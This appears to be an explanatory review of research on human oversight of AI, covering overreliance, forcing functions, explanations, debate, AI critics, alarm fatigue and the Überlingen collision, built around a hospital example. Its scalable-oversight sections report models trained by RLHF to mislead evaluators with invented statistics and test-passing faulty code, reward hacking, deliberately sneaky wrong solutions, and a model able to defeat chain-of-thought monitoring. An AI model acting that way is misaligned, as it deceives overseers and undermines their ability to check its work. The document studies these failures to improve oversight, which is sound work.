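The table shows how often people picked out the high-carbohydrate ingredient when the AI had got it wrong.

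| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | 51% | 27% | 26% |

Nearly half of the people without an AI found the right ingredient, so the task was doable, but hardly anyone who had an AI and its explanation did. Forcing recovered a little less than half of this loss.

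Forcing didn't improve accuracy across all the meals, however. People with forcing functions chose the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for people with plain explanations. For these averages to be so close, forcing must have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, from roughly 72% to 67%. Whether forcing is worthwhile therefore depends on whether following the AI when it's wrong does more harm than rejecting it when it's right.

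Users' reactions were less hostile than the researchers had expected. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for plain explanations. They also reported trusting them slightly less and wanting to use them less, but both differences could be due to chance. More worryingly, the people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a hospital that let staff vote on the design might choose one that encouraged overreliance.

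The benefit also varied with need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, forcing helped people both high and low in this trait to find the high-carbohydrate ingredient. But only those who enjoyed mental effort became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

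None of the three forcing functions did significantly better than the others, so the hospital could choose whichever disrupts work least. For a routine assessment at the start of a shift, the nurse could record her own estimate of each patient's risk before seeing the system's. A compulsory wait would be a bad idea for an urgent alert. The experiment took about 15 minutes, so it doesn't show whether people would learn to click through the extra step after a month of night shifts.

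### Making advice cheaper to check

Forcing functions are meant to interrupt a habit of overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) instead describes overreliance as a choice about effort. People can do a task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. Many will accept it unchecked if checking an explanation is nearly as much work as doing the task.

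A simplified version of this cost-benefit account is that a person checks the AI's answer when:

p × b > c

Checking an AI's answer is worthwhile when pb is greater than c, where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, b is the benefit of catching the mistake, and c is the value of the time and effort checking takes. Suppose an AI errs one time in five. If each correct answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents on average. If a correct answer earns one cent, checking is worth only a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone should bother. A designer can reduce overreliance by raising b or lowering c, whereas telling people that AI makes mistakes affects only their estimate of p.

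Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The basic explanation was a highlighted line showing the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which people found hard to solve alone, but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same route but were harder to follow, and people who got them overrelied as much as those who got no explanation. People overrelied less when each correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last experiment, people valued an explanation more when it was easier to understand or the task was harder.

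The most striking result came from a version that turned the route blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version followed the AI's wrong answers. The group had only 15 people, however. The blue line also effectively marked the mistake, so designers could build such an explanation only for a system whose errors software can already detect. Still, the result suggests that people will reject wrong advice when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

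Fok and Weld generalise this, claiming that explanations of individual decisions help only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. They compare good explanations to solutions of certain mathematical puzzles. For example, colouring a large network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour may take an enormous search, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once.

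Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, which included mazes and trivia questions, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, people did equally well when given only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, and they accept that verifiability is a matter of degree. Verifiability also offers little help with predictions. When a model advises a judge on whether a defendant will commit another crime, the judge can't check the answer from a list of factors.

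Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant here. They are right about mazes, where an unbroken route to an exit proves the exit is correct however the AI found it. But on the ward, checking a reason doesn't check the conclusion. The nurse who counted normal breaths and dismissed a correct alert had carefully checked its stated reason, but that wasn't the model's real reason. A checkable reason is therefore safe to rely on only if the conclusion depends on it.

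The hospital could still make checking easier by showing the underlying readings beside the alert. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* offers weak support for this. In that 2026 study, people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying less on the AI, while people who used its explanations reported relying on it more. These are correlations, and sceptical people may just be more likely to look at the evidence. Showing the readings beside alerts would also not help a patient for whom the system raised no alert, so the nurse still needs a routine of looking at patients regardless of the screen.

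### When people reject good advice

Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment resisted wrong advice fairly well, but even with explanations they rejected correct advice more than 60% of the time, so doing more to make them think before accepting advice would probably have been the wrong remedy.

Algorithm aversion is one source of underreliance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), after experiments in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had watched the model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They seemed to forgive a person's errors more readily than a machine's. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people may also be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks.

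In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people adjust a model's forecasts. This made people considerably more likely to choose the model, and their forecasts improved as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control but didn't need much. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process.

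This remedy is easy to apply, but it worked because the model was better than the people, so almost anything that got them to use it would have raised their accuracy. With a poor model, the same sense of control could make people comfortable with bad forecasts. The ward could let the nurse adjust a patient's risk score within a narrow range and record why. Her changes would show the developers where staff and system disagree.

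Experts can also give an AI too little weight without disliking it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions didn't consistently help. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and didn't allow for the overlap between what they and the AI had seen.

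A made-up case shows why these two mistakes are hard to correct together. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply the odds by 16 if it is entirely new information:

(1 ÷ 4) × 16 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance

If a radiologist starts with odds of 1 to 4 for a diagnosis, and an AI's prediction should multiply those odds by 16, giving the prediction half its proper weight means multiplying by the square root of 16, which is 4. She then arrives at an even chance. But if she and the AI are both responding to the same shadow on the image, her estimate already includes part of the AI's evidence, and multiplying by 16 would count the shadow twice. Telling her to trust the AI more would help with the underweighting but could make the double counting worse.

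Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. Nobody then has to weigh the AI's prediction, but no radiologist checks the cases the AI handles, which a hospital may be unwilling to accept. The radiologists saw predictions without reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether a good explanation would have helped.

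Another proposal is to vary the help with the person's attitude. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) puts forward the hypothesis that explanations supporting the AI's answer work best when shown only at moments of low trust, because a doubtful person will examine them more critically. The difficulty on a ward is that low trust may be deserved. A system that argued harder whenever the nurse doubted it would need very good evidence that it was usually right at those moments. (Staff who ignore alarms because most of them are false have a different problem, and need fewer false alarms more than they need persuading.)

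### Training people where a system fails

Training could in principle raise both rates, because someone who knows where a system fails can follow it elsewhere with more confidence. Whether it can depends on the kind of errors the system makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern, from random ones, which nobody can learn to spot. If all of a system's errors are random, the best policy is to follow either the person or the system, whichever is right more often.

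When errors are systematic, developers can teach new users the pattern in an onboarding course. Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used software to find groups of similar cases where people had relied on an AI too much or too little. A language model described each group in plain English, and people then practised on examples from it. This training made people more accurate when an AI helped them look for traffic lights in noisy images. It didn't clearly help people answer general knowledge questions with a chatbot, whose mistakes may be harder to sum up in a few rules.

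For the nurse, one such rule might be that the system misses infections in patients who take drugs that slow the heart. She could learn that in a minute and apply it at the bedside. The hospital would have to recheck the rule after every software update, since an outdated rule would lead her to distrust the system in cases it now gets right.

The case for general courses in AI literacy is weaker. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) compared several tutorials for people without technical training. An interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task, but none of the tutorials changed how much weaker performers relied on the model. This makes sense, because people gain little from knowing that a model can be wrong if they can't tell when it is.

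Even 20 hours of AI literacy training doesn't remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases, with advice from a chatbot, to doctors in Pakistan who had completed that much training. Doctors who got deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases scored about 73% on average, and those who got no planted errors scored about 85%. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

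According to Buçinca and colleagues, medical studies also indicate that forcing functions, which push doctors to think carefully at the moment of decision, improve diagnostic accuracy more than courses that warn doctors about their biases. The hospital might therefore do best to turn its rule about heart drugs into a short prompt on the relevant alerts, and use the course to explain why the prompt is there.

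### Do people with AI advice beat the AI alone?

Single experiments give mixed results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination did worse in decision tasks but showed gains in tasks that involved creating content.

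The results also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. People and AI together beat either one alone when people were better, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI, though this compares different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappears if one counts only the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

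Most of those systems were older than today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find new studies, extract their results and update the averages. It covers an almost entirely different set of experiments and finds the same pattern. People do better with AI than alone, but the pair does worse than the better of the two would alone. Agents can misread studies, so the exact averages are somewhat uncertain, but the agreement between the two analyses makes it less likely that the shortfall was limited to older systems.

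Explanations seem to add little to these averages. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) found that people performed better with explained AI advice than with no support, but only slightly better than with the advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Experiments with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the real benefit may be smaller. The average can also hide successes such as the mazes, where the explanation made a hard task easy to check, because in many other experiments it didn't.

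There is less evidence from clinical work with language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians working with a model did not always do better than the model alone. Clinical documents improved in quality, but still had factual error rates of about 26% to 36%. Three studies measured time and found no overall saving. Wang and colleagues call for trials in real clinical settings, with screens that show the model's uncertainty and help clinicians verify its output. A trial useful to the hospital would have to compare nurses alone, the system alone and the two together, and record each nurse's judgement before she sees the alert.

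## What helps when people cannot check an explanation alone?

Suppose the hospital asks an AI system to rewrite the software behind its alerts. The system produces several thousand lines of code and a clear explanation of why the code is correct. The engineer who has to approve the change understands every sentence of the explanation, but can't tell from it whether the code will work and has no time to check each line. Unlike the nurse, who could look at her patient, the engineer has only the text to go on, and a system that writes well could describe faulty code just as clearly.

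Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight: how people can supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't do, or fully check, themselves.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model until its answers score well. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, this training rewards the model for producing such answers.

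*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on people in two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The study tried two reward models on this task, one built for it and one trained on general ratings of chatbots. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it.

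| Task | Evaluators' errors, before and after training | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, yet evaluators approved their answers 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often. Carelessness doesn't explain the increase, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

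Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent and might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented statistics and selective quotations were more believable. The model's programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on writing a few tests of their own, which the wrong programs often passed. The training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. An engineer who tries a few obvious cases is in much the same position as the students.

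Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a review on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the reading task. The model saw only the beginning of each text, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the text. Neither model could therefore learn to favour correct answers, which left little to learn except persuasion. When the reviewers supplied the full texts and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign that the model was gaming its reward.

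Wen's team told the reviewers that they had limited the information deliberately, because human raters often have too little as well. The reviewers repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't rerun the tests on people. Their criticism still seems strong enough to rule out using the figures in the table to estimate what a well-run training process does. But the figures do show how people fare against a model that has learned to argue but not to be right. In the reading task, people accepted about two-thirds of its wrong answers.

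### Training a model to be checkable

One remedy changes what the training rewards. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions to school maths problems that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. They wanted the pair to have two properties. If v(x, z) is the verifier's estimate of the probability that solution z to problem x is correct, then:

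- completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and v(x, z) = 1 for each of them;
- soundness means that v(x, z) = 0 for every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write to fool the verifier.

No real model achieves either perfectly, so the researchers aimed for an approximation, in repeated rounds:

1. They train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
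2. They instruct the prover to play one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. They add the new solutions, including the successful tricks, to the verifier's training material and begin again.

A helpful prover lost as much reward for a convincing wrong solution as it would have gained for an equally convincing correct one. Any prover, whatever its role, received a fixed penalty for a solution that convinced the verifier less than average.

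The sneaky solutions became subtler. In one problem, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In OpenAI's research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), an early sneaky solution multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, then does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. A reader can catch the first mistake by checking the multiplication, but has to go back to the question to catch the second.

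To see whether people benefited, the researchers gave paid checkers 45 seconds to judge each solution. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer as on those from the original, less accurate model. They did as well on the helpful prover's solutions as on the original model's. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions written for a small verifier were also easier for people to check, since the prover had never been trained on human judgements of clarity.

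The helpful prover was clearer but less accurate, making only about half the accuracy gain that training for correctness alone produced. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. The method worked when the verifier's training used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. The researchers acknowledge that poor settings may have caused some of this.

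Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy by splitting the job between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites the solution so that a weak verifier can check it. Their solver got 57.0% of test problems right and their translator 56.9%, while a single model trained to do both got 22.3%. They used small, old models and didn't test the translations on people, so the result shows that rewriting can preserve accuracy, but not that people find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

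Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer. This is much weaker than the usual meaning of faithfulness, because the translator can reach the same answer by a completely different argument. As with the highlighted maze routes, this weaker standard is enough for an engineer who only needs to verify the result, but not for an investigator who wants to know why the system wrote the code that way.

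A model's written reasoning is not a stable record of its reasons either. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model could defeat monitoring of its chain of thought under adversarial conditions, although most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed it to try. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the overview describes a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6.

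### Two models arguing before a judge

If a person can't find the flaw in an argument, a second AI system might find it for them. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable models defend opposite answers over several rounds and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the dispute, which should be easier than finding the mistakes unaided.

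In early debate experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), they argued about a story that the judge couldn't read in full. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, both human and AI, and training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Wen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, possibly because their evaluators heard only one side. Khan and colleagues' debaters also argued largely through quotations that software had checked against the story, so judges could rely on the quotations without trusting the debaters who chose them.

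Most disputes don't come with verified quotations, and debate had less encouraging results in those. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which debaters had no hidden text and AI judges did not consistently do better than when they answered alone. It also cites a 2026 study that found debate helpful only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong.

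AI debate has had some success with people who already hold an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested it on factual claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims with 70.1% accuracy using debate, and AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Carro and colleagues used stronger debaters and topics that few people know much about, such as "mirror life", a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three short arguments for a true statement, and another copy wrote three for a false one. The researchers recruited 507 people and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. For comparison, some people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for either the true statement or the false one.

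| How people reached their judgement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain of 16 percentage points from debate alone is statistically significant, but it overstates how much debate helped. Guessing gets half of these questions right, so guessing alone would have raised people's scores from 41% to about 50%. The percentages imply that only about 90 people were in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, and with groups that small, the difference between their final scores (57.6% and 48.8%) could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports debate over a single adviser only weakly, and even after a debate people got more than 40% of the answers wrong.

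Two of its other findings could help an organisation that used debate. First, judgements people made with high confidence after a debate were more likely to be correct. In a larger pool that included people who went on to discuss their answers, 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with at least 85% confidence. Only about a quarter of judgements were that confident, so the hospital would need another plan for the rest. Second, discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, so it may be better to collect several independent votes than to hold a meeting.

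AI judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. This is consistent with the COVID-19 experiment, where the AI judges were more accurate than people, because a judge can be accurate without gaining much from a debate. A hospital therefore couldn't assume that replacing its human judges with cheaper AI ones would preserve the benefit.

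### An AI critic that points out faults

A critic is simpler to use than a debate. One model does the work and another lists what is wrong with it. For example, the engineer might receive the new code with a note that line 212 fails when a patient has no recorded temperature, and she could then check that one line. OpenAI reported in early research that larger models were better at criticising their own work, and that their criticism improved with size more than their summaries did. If that continued, overseers would get better help as the systems they oversee grew.

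McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to critique code written by other models. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critic models' reviews to a human reviewer's in 63% of cases, and the critic models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critic models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless", although most of that data wasn't code.

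The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. When most work is sound, these false warnings can outnumber the real ones. Suppose ten of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic flags eight of them but also wrongly flags 18 of the 90 good programs. The engineer gets 26 warnings, and only eight are real. If she believes them all, she sends back 18 good programs. If she gets used to false warnings, she may dismiss the real ones, as the nurse did with her alerts. McAleese and colleagues found that a person working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The person apparently helped mainly by filtering the warnings, which requires enough skill to check a specific complaint.

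Later research used critics during training, with stronger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a solver, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on hard maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without access to the answers. When the judge saw only the solution, its approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell, much as Wen and colleagues had feared. In a second version, a copy of the solver acted as a critic, arguing that each solution was wrong and earning whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

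The improvement in peak accuracy is small. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that the improvement lasts, because developers without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Kenton and colleagues got this result only after limiting the critic to at most 150 words per critique. In their first attempts, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every case, even when the solution was right, because length swayed the judge. The limit solved this problem, but it also stops a critic from explaining a complicated fault properly. People may need similar protection, since AI persuaders change opinions mainly by supplying more claims. However, Kenton and colleagues used only AI judges, so the right limit for an engineer is unknown.

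### When the truth is not easier to defend

All three remedies assume that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, or that false claims are easier to discredit than true ones. This assumption holds well in school maths, because a wrong solution contains a wrong step and anyone who finds it can show it to others. In other subjects, true claims may have little or no such advantage.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that it can disappear even in school maths when the judge is an AI model. Zhou had a small model answer problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on the ones it preferred. Zhou kept the model from reasoning at length before answering, to leave plenty of room for error. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% of the answers were correct. The wrong answers also fooled other companies' models,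 and a panel of three different models accepted 55% of them even when all three had to agree.

When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the one in front of it, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou merely told it to work the problem out again. One of the forcing functions that Buçinca and colleagues tried on people works the same way. Committing to an answer first helps least with problems people can't solve themselves, which is where they most need help. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems by itself. A judge that can't solve a problem and accepts only answers that match its own will reject the right answer along with the wrong ones.

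Adding more judges doesn't necessarily favor the correct answer either. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to start from a true belief about a debate's topic and others from a false one, then put them on panels after the debate. In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the judges given false beliefs may have followed their instructions more closely. Still, a hospital that wants a second opinion would be wise to get it from a different model.

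An argument can also be too long for anyone to refute. The honest debater may be sure that a thousand-step proof contains a mistake but be unable to say where, so the judge has to weigh a detailed case against a vague objection. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Carro and colleagues cite a form of debate proposed to handle them, but the work is theoretical so far.

Forecasts are also difficult to judge because the evidence available at the time may not settle them. If one model argues that a patient will get worse tonight and another argues that he won't, both can cite accurate readings without saying anything false. The judge may then defer to whichever system seems to know more, and *Confirmation bias* warns that inappropriate deference is more likely when people believe an AI system knows more than they do.

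The difficulty probably grows as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill between overseer and system. Success rates fell in all four games as the system grew stronger.

The engineer has an advantage over anyone judging a forecast or a long proof, because she can run the new code on past patients' records and see whether it raises the right alerts. She should choose records that neither the system nor its critic has seen, including those of unusual patients, because training in Wen and colleagues' experiment produced programs that passed the simple tests people tend to write even when they were wrong. Zhou likewise compared answers with solutions kept out of the training and found that the judge was approving wrong ones.

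## What helps when people understand a warning and do not act?

Suppose the engineer runs the new alert software on past patients' records and finds that it misses infections in people with kidney disease. The launch is on Monday, only the head of IT can postpone it, and he isn't answering his phone. A better explanation of the fault wouldn't help her, because she already knows exactly what is wrong.

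### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe what else she needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
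- Self-control: she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow it through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

Understanding an explanation contributes only to epistemic access and may not be enough to provide it. The nurse could know exactly why the system flagged a patient but not whom to call.

An overseer may seem to have causal power but lack it. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an action that the workplace routinely disregards. If the nurse can forward an alert only to an inbox that nobody reads at night, she has a pseudo-option. Stopping a whole production line is unattractive, but it is a real option if the button works.

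Self-control depends on the job as well as on character. For example, watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so uneventful that no normal person could stay attentive. Good people can also lack fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict.

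The nurse could fail to act on an alert she understands for any of these reasons, and the remedies differ:

| What is missing | On the ward | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She may not order blood tests, and the doctor is in the operating theatre | A standing order that lets her take blood after an alert |
| Epistemic access | She knows the reasons for the alert but not the next step | An instruction on the alert |
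| Self-control | She is too exhausted to keep track of her patients | Shorter shifts or a second nurse |
| Fitting intentions | She fears a reprimand for waking the senior doctor | A rule that requires the call and protects the caller |

On this account, an overseer who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. So a hospital can't make a nurse morally responsible for a patient just by naming her as the overseer. If she has no way to get him tested or treated, whoever set up the ward that way is responsible.

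Sterz and colleagues also list factors they expect to help or hinder oversight. They expect a more understandable system to improve only epistemic access, while training could help with all four conditions. They base these judgements on earlier research in several fields and do not measure how much each factor contributes. They also leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because it varies with the context. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why a warning failed than for certifying that an overseer is good enough.

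### The arithmetic of alarm fatigue

Hospital staff who hear many false alarms often begin to respond slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded the monitors in a California hospital's intensive care units for 31 days and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the more than 12,000 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms they checked, about 89% were false.

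As with the AI critic's warnings about code, false alarms can outnumber real ones even in a fairly accurate system if the event it looks for is rare. If p is the share of checks in which the event is really present, d is the share of real events that the system detects, and f is the share of other checks that set off a false alarm, then:

share of alarms that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

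Suppose the ward's system makes 10,000 checks and a patient is really getting worse in 1% of them. It detects 90% of these cases.

| | False alarms in 5% of other checks | False alarms in 1% of other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 48% |

Better wording would not change either percentage, because it does not affect which patients set off the alarm. Better detection would not help much either. If the system caught every real case but still gave false alarms in 5% of other checks, only 17% of its alarms would be real.

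This is partly a problem of trust and partly one of time. Even a nurse who trusts each alarm exactly the right amount may not have time to answer them all. If each check on a patient takes five minutes, answering every alarm takes about 49 hours of work at the higher false alarm rate and about 16 hours at the lower one.

Reducing false alarms usually has a drawback. The simplest method is to raise the score at which the system sounds an alarm, but the system then misses more patients. If the false alarm rate fell to 1% and detection fell from 90% to 70%, about 41% of alarms would be real, but 20 more of the 100 real cases would get no alarm. The hospital could instead use the system only for patients at higher risk. In a group where 5% of checks are real cases, about 49% of alarms would be real even at the original false alarm rate. Patients outside that group would then depend entirely on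 ordinary observation.

### Settling in advance which warning to follow

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were flying towards the same point above Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that coordinates between aircraft so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens, noticed the danger late and told the passenger jet's crew to descend, seconds before their TCAS instructed them to climb.

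According to the German accident investigators' 2004 report, the co-pilot pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they descended. The cargo crew also descended, following their own system's instruction, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died in the collision.

The co-pilot had noticed the warning, understood it and passed it on, but the crew had no settled rule for choosing between the system and the controller. The investigators found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The passenger jet's manual treated the controller's instructions as more important and TCAS as an additional aid.

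There is good reason to follow TCAS in such a conflict, because it has already coordinated the two aircraft, whereas the controller may not know what instructions it has given either crew. But pilots can't be expected to work this out in a few seconds. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, clarified its procedures so that pilots follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

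Pilots still didn't always comply after the new rule. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports that pilots near Boston who were instructed to climb reacted as quickly and strongly as the system's designers had assumed in only 13% of cases. In 63% they moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and in 24% they moved in the opposite direction. Some of the pilots in the last group had probably seen the other aircraft and decided that they didn't need to climb. The paper doesn't compare these figures with the years before the rule, so they don't show how much the rule helped.

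Engineers have since tried to make the instruction easier to carry out. Some pilots had reacted the wrong way to "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", so a later version of TCAS says "Level off, level off" instead. Airbus also developed an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre. The rule helps pilots who are unsure whom to obey, the new wording helps those who are unsure what to do, and the autopilot mode helps those who are slow to act.

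Whether a rule requiring people to obey a system's instructions is a good one depends on how reliable the system is and how much harm an unnecessary action would do. The rule makes sense for TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, because following an unnecessary instruction usually does little harm, while ignoring a necessary one can kill everyone on board. It would be dangerous on a hospital ward where 85% of alarms are false and the instruction is to give a strong drug. A rule requiring only an extra set of observations after each alarm would be much safer.

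### Getting a sepsis alert to someone who can treat the patient

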